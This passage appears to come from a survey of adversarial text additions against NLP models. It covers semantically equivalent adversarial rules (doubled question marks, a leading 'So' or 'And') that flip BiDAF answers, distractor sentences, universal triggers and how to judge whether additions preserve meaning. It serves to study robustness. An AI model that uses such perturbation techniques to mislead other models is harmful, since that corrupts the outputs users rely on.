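Frias measured how often an NLI model ranked a faithful rewrite above one that changed the meaning, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The model did so 83% of the time on the first set of texts but 53% on a second set from a separate writing session. The second set had only 30 altered and 10 faithful texts, and the uncertainty ranged from 36% to 71%, so the model may be somewhat better than chance. Neither set was designed to test distractors or triggers.

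Using an NLI model to check whether added text preserves meaning is also circular, because the added text can disrupt the model's judgement. Tautologies and single-word triggers both mislead NLI models.

### Small additions that do preserve meaning

Some added text passes even a strict test of meaning. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) looked for simple rewriting rules that change a model's answer without changing the input's meaning. Most of their rules replace words, for example changing "What is" to "What's", but several only add text to a question.

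The search begins with paraphrases. A translation system translates a sentence into French or Portuguese and back, which gives a probability P(x′ | x) for each possible paraphrase x′ of a sentence x. These probabilities aren't comparable between sentences, because a sentence with many good paraphrases has to divide the probability among them. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore divide by the probability of getting the original sentence back:

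S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x)).

"Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models" accepts a paraphrase if its probability under a paraphrase model is at least 0.0008 times the probability of repeating the original sentence. If the original has a probability of 0.2, for example, a paraphrase needs at least 0.00016. The cut-off was chosen using human judgements. When an accepted paraphrase changes the model's answer, a program turns the edit into general rules and discards any rule that it estimates to preserve meaning less than 90% of the time. It then selects the remaining rules that cause many errors on different inputs, and people decide which of these to keep.

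The table lists three rules that add text to questions for BiDAF. The last column shows the share of previously correct answers that became wrong.

| Rule | Example | Answer before → after | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the question mark | How long is the Rhine?? | 1,230 km → more than 1,050,000 | 3% |
| Put "So" before "what" | So what was Ghandi's work called? | Satyagraha → Civil Disobedience | 2% |
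| Put "And" before "what" | And what did Tesla develop in 1887? | an induction motor → laboratory | 2% |

Like universal triggers, these additions work on many inputs, but few people would say they change the question. "And" may suggest that another question came before, which is a small difference in tone. The additions are also much weaker than distractor sentences. AddSent reduced the average F1 of four systems by more than half, but the comparison is rough because AddSent creates a new sentence for each question and the measures differ.

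Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people agreed with the automatic filter on two other tasks, answering questions about images and classifying film reviews. The 26 participants, who had all studied machine learning or language processing, accepted an average of 17.3 out of 20 rules for reviews but only 8.7 for image questions. One rejected rule changed "on" to "in", which turned questions such as "What is on the background?" into "What is in the background?" A filter based on paraphrases is therefore useful for proposing candidate rules, but it can't replace a human check.

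### Six additions compared

The table compares six additions on Morris and colleagues' four constraints and on whether the correct output stays the same. It uses the number of added words as a proxy for overlap. Human tests support the last-column entries for the tautology and the AddSent sentence. The other entries are judgements about the wording.

| Addition | Same meaning? | Grammatical? | Words added | Unsuspicious? | Same correct output? |
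|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "and true is true", after an NLI hypothesis | Yes, logically | Yes | 4 | No | Yes, for nearly all pairs |
| AddSent's Jeff Dean sentence, after a passage | No, it adds a claim | Yes | 11 | Doubtful | Yes |
| AddAny string, after a passage | Nearly, it makes no clear claim | No | 10 | No | Probably |
| "nobody", before an entailed NLI hypothesis | Doubtful, it may reverse it | Usually not | 1 | No | Doubtful |
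| "zoning tapping fiennes", before a film review | Nearly, it makes no clear claim | No | 3 | No | Probably |
| The fact about cats, after a mathematics problem | No, it adds a fact | Yes | 9 | Doubtful | Yes |

No addition clearly satisfies all four constraints, and none of the constraints reliably identifies the additions that leave the correct output unchanged. The shortest addition is the most likely to change it. The two ungrammatical strings and the two sentences that clearly add information probably don't change it. A tester who strictly enforced the semantics constraint would reject the fact about cats, even though that fact can't affect the probability of getting heads.

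### Should the meaning stay the same, or only the correct output?

For tasks with a fixed answer, there is a good case for checking directly whether the added text changes the correct answer, rather than whether it changes the meaning. Researchers mostly require the same meaning to keep the correct answer the same, so the requirement adds little when people can give the answer themselves. It also excludes many useful tests that add irrelevant facts, which real documents contain. For example, a model might give the wrong opening time for a bakery because the passage mentions a second one, and that error is worth finding.

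*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* allows a comparison of the two standards for attacks that replace words. Its participants gave most of the altered texts the expected sentiment label. But when they saw each altered text beside its original and rated how well the meaning had survived, the average was only 2.11 on a scale from 1 ("No") to 4 ("Yes"). Many texts thus kept their label even though readers thought much of their meaning had changed.

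The meaning rating and the share of expected labels were still correlated across the nine attacks, with a coefficient of about 0.87. BAE and CLARE had the lowest meaning ratings, at 1.7, and the lowest shares of expected labels. For word replacement, preserving the meaning is therefore a reasonable guide to preserving the label. The one clear exception was an attack by Kuleshov and colleagues, which kept the expected label for 86.8% of texts despite a meaning rating of only 2.09.

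This correlation may not hold for added text, and the researchers warn that insertions could give different results. The correlation could be much weaker in a test with many distractors, which change the meaning but not the answer.

The stricter standard is easiest to justify for tasks whose output should reflect the whole input. If someone adds the Jeff Dean sentence to a paragraph, a correct translation must mention Jeff Dean. A model that translates the new sentence correctly would then lose points because the old reference translation doesn't include it. Michel and colleagues' requirement therefore makes sense for translation. It would also make sense for a detailed summary, though a one-sentence summary could reasonably leave Jeff Dean out.

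They found some evidence that ignoring the requirement can worsen translation. When they trained a French-to-English model only on sentences with unrestricted word replacements and kept the old translations, its chrF on ordinary sentences fell from 55.7% to 53.4%. When they trained it on sentences with swapped letters, which readers can usually undo, its chrF was 55.6%. They attribute the larger drop to examples in which the old translation no longer fitted the new sentence.

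Added text can also change a passage's meaning without changing its class label. Adding "though it drags a little" to a glowing review makes it less favourable, but most people would still call it positive. If a model's score for the review falls from 0.95 to 0.80, the lower score may be correct. Checking that the label stays the same is therefore adequate if the test counts only changes of class as errors, but not if it counts any change in the score.

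Requiring the label to stay the same also does not limit how much text an attacker may add. Someone could put a short review in the middle of a long novel and ask for the review's sentiment. The correct answer would be the same, but the task would now include finding the review. Jia and Liang address this problem by requiring closeness, which they do not define. For added text, a simple limit on length would largely solve it too.

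The most defensible rule is that added text must preserve the input's meaning in tasks where the output has to convey the whole input, and must preserve the correct output in other tasks. The rule should also state a limit on the amount of added text. People have to check this in both cases. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* found that participants sometimes disagreed with the expected label even when a text was unaltered, so a test of triggers would also need people to label the original inputs. Otherwise, ordinary disagreement would look like an effect of the added words.

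The study also avoided showing anyone both versions of a text during the labelling task. A reader who has just seen the original review can easily spot an addition such as "zoning tapping fiennes" and ignore it. The instructions should ask people to label the whole text, without hinting that some of it doesn't belong, unless the model gets that hint too.
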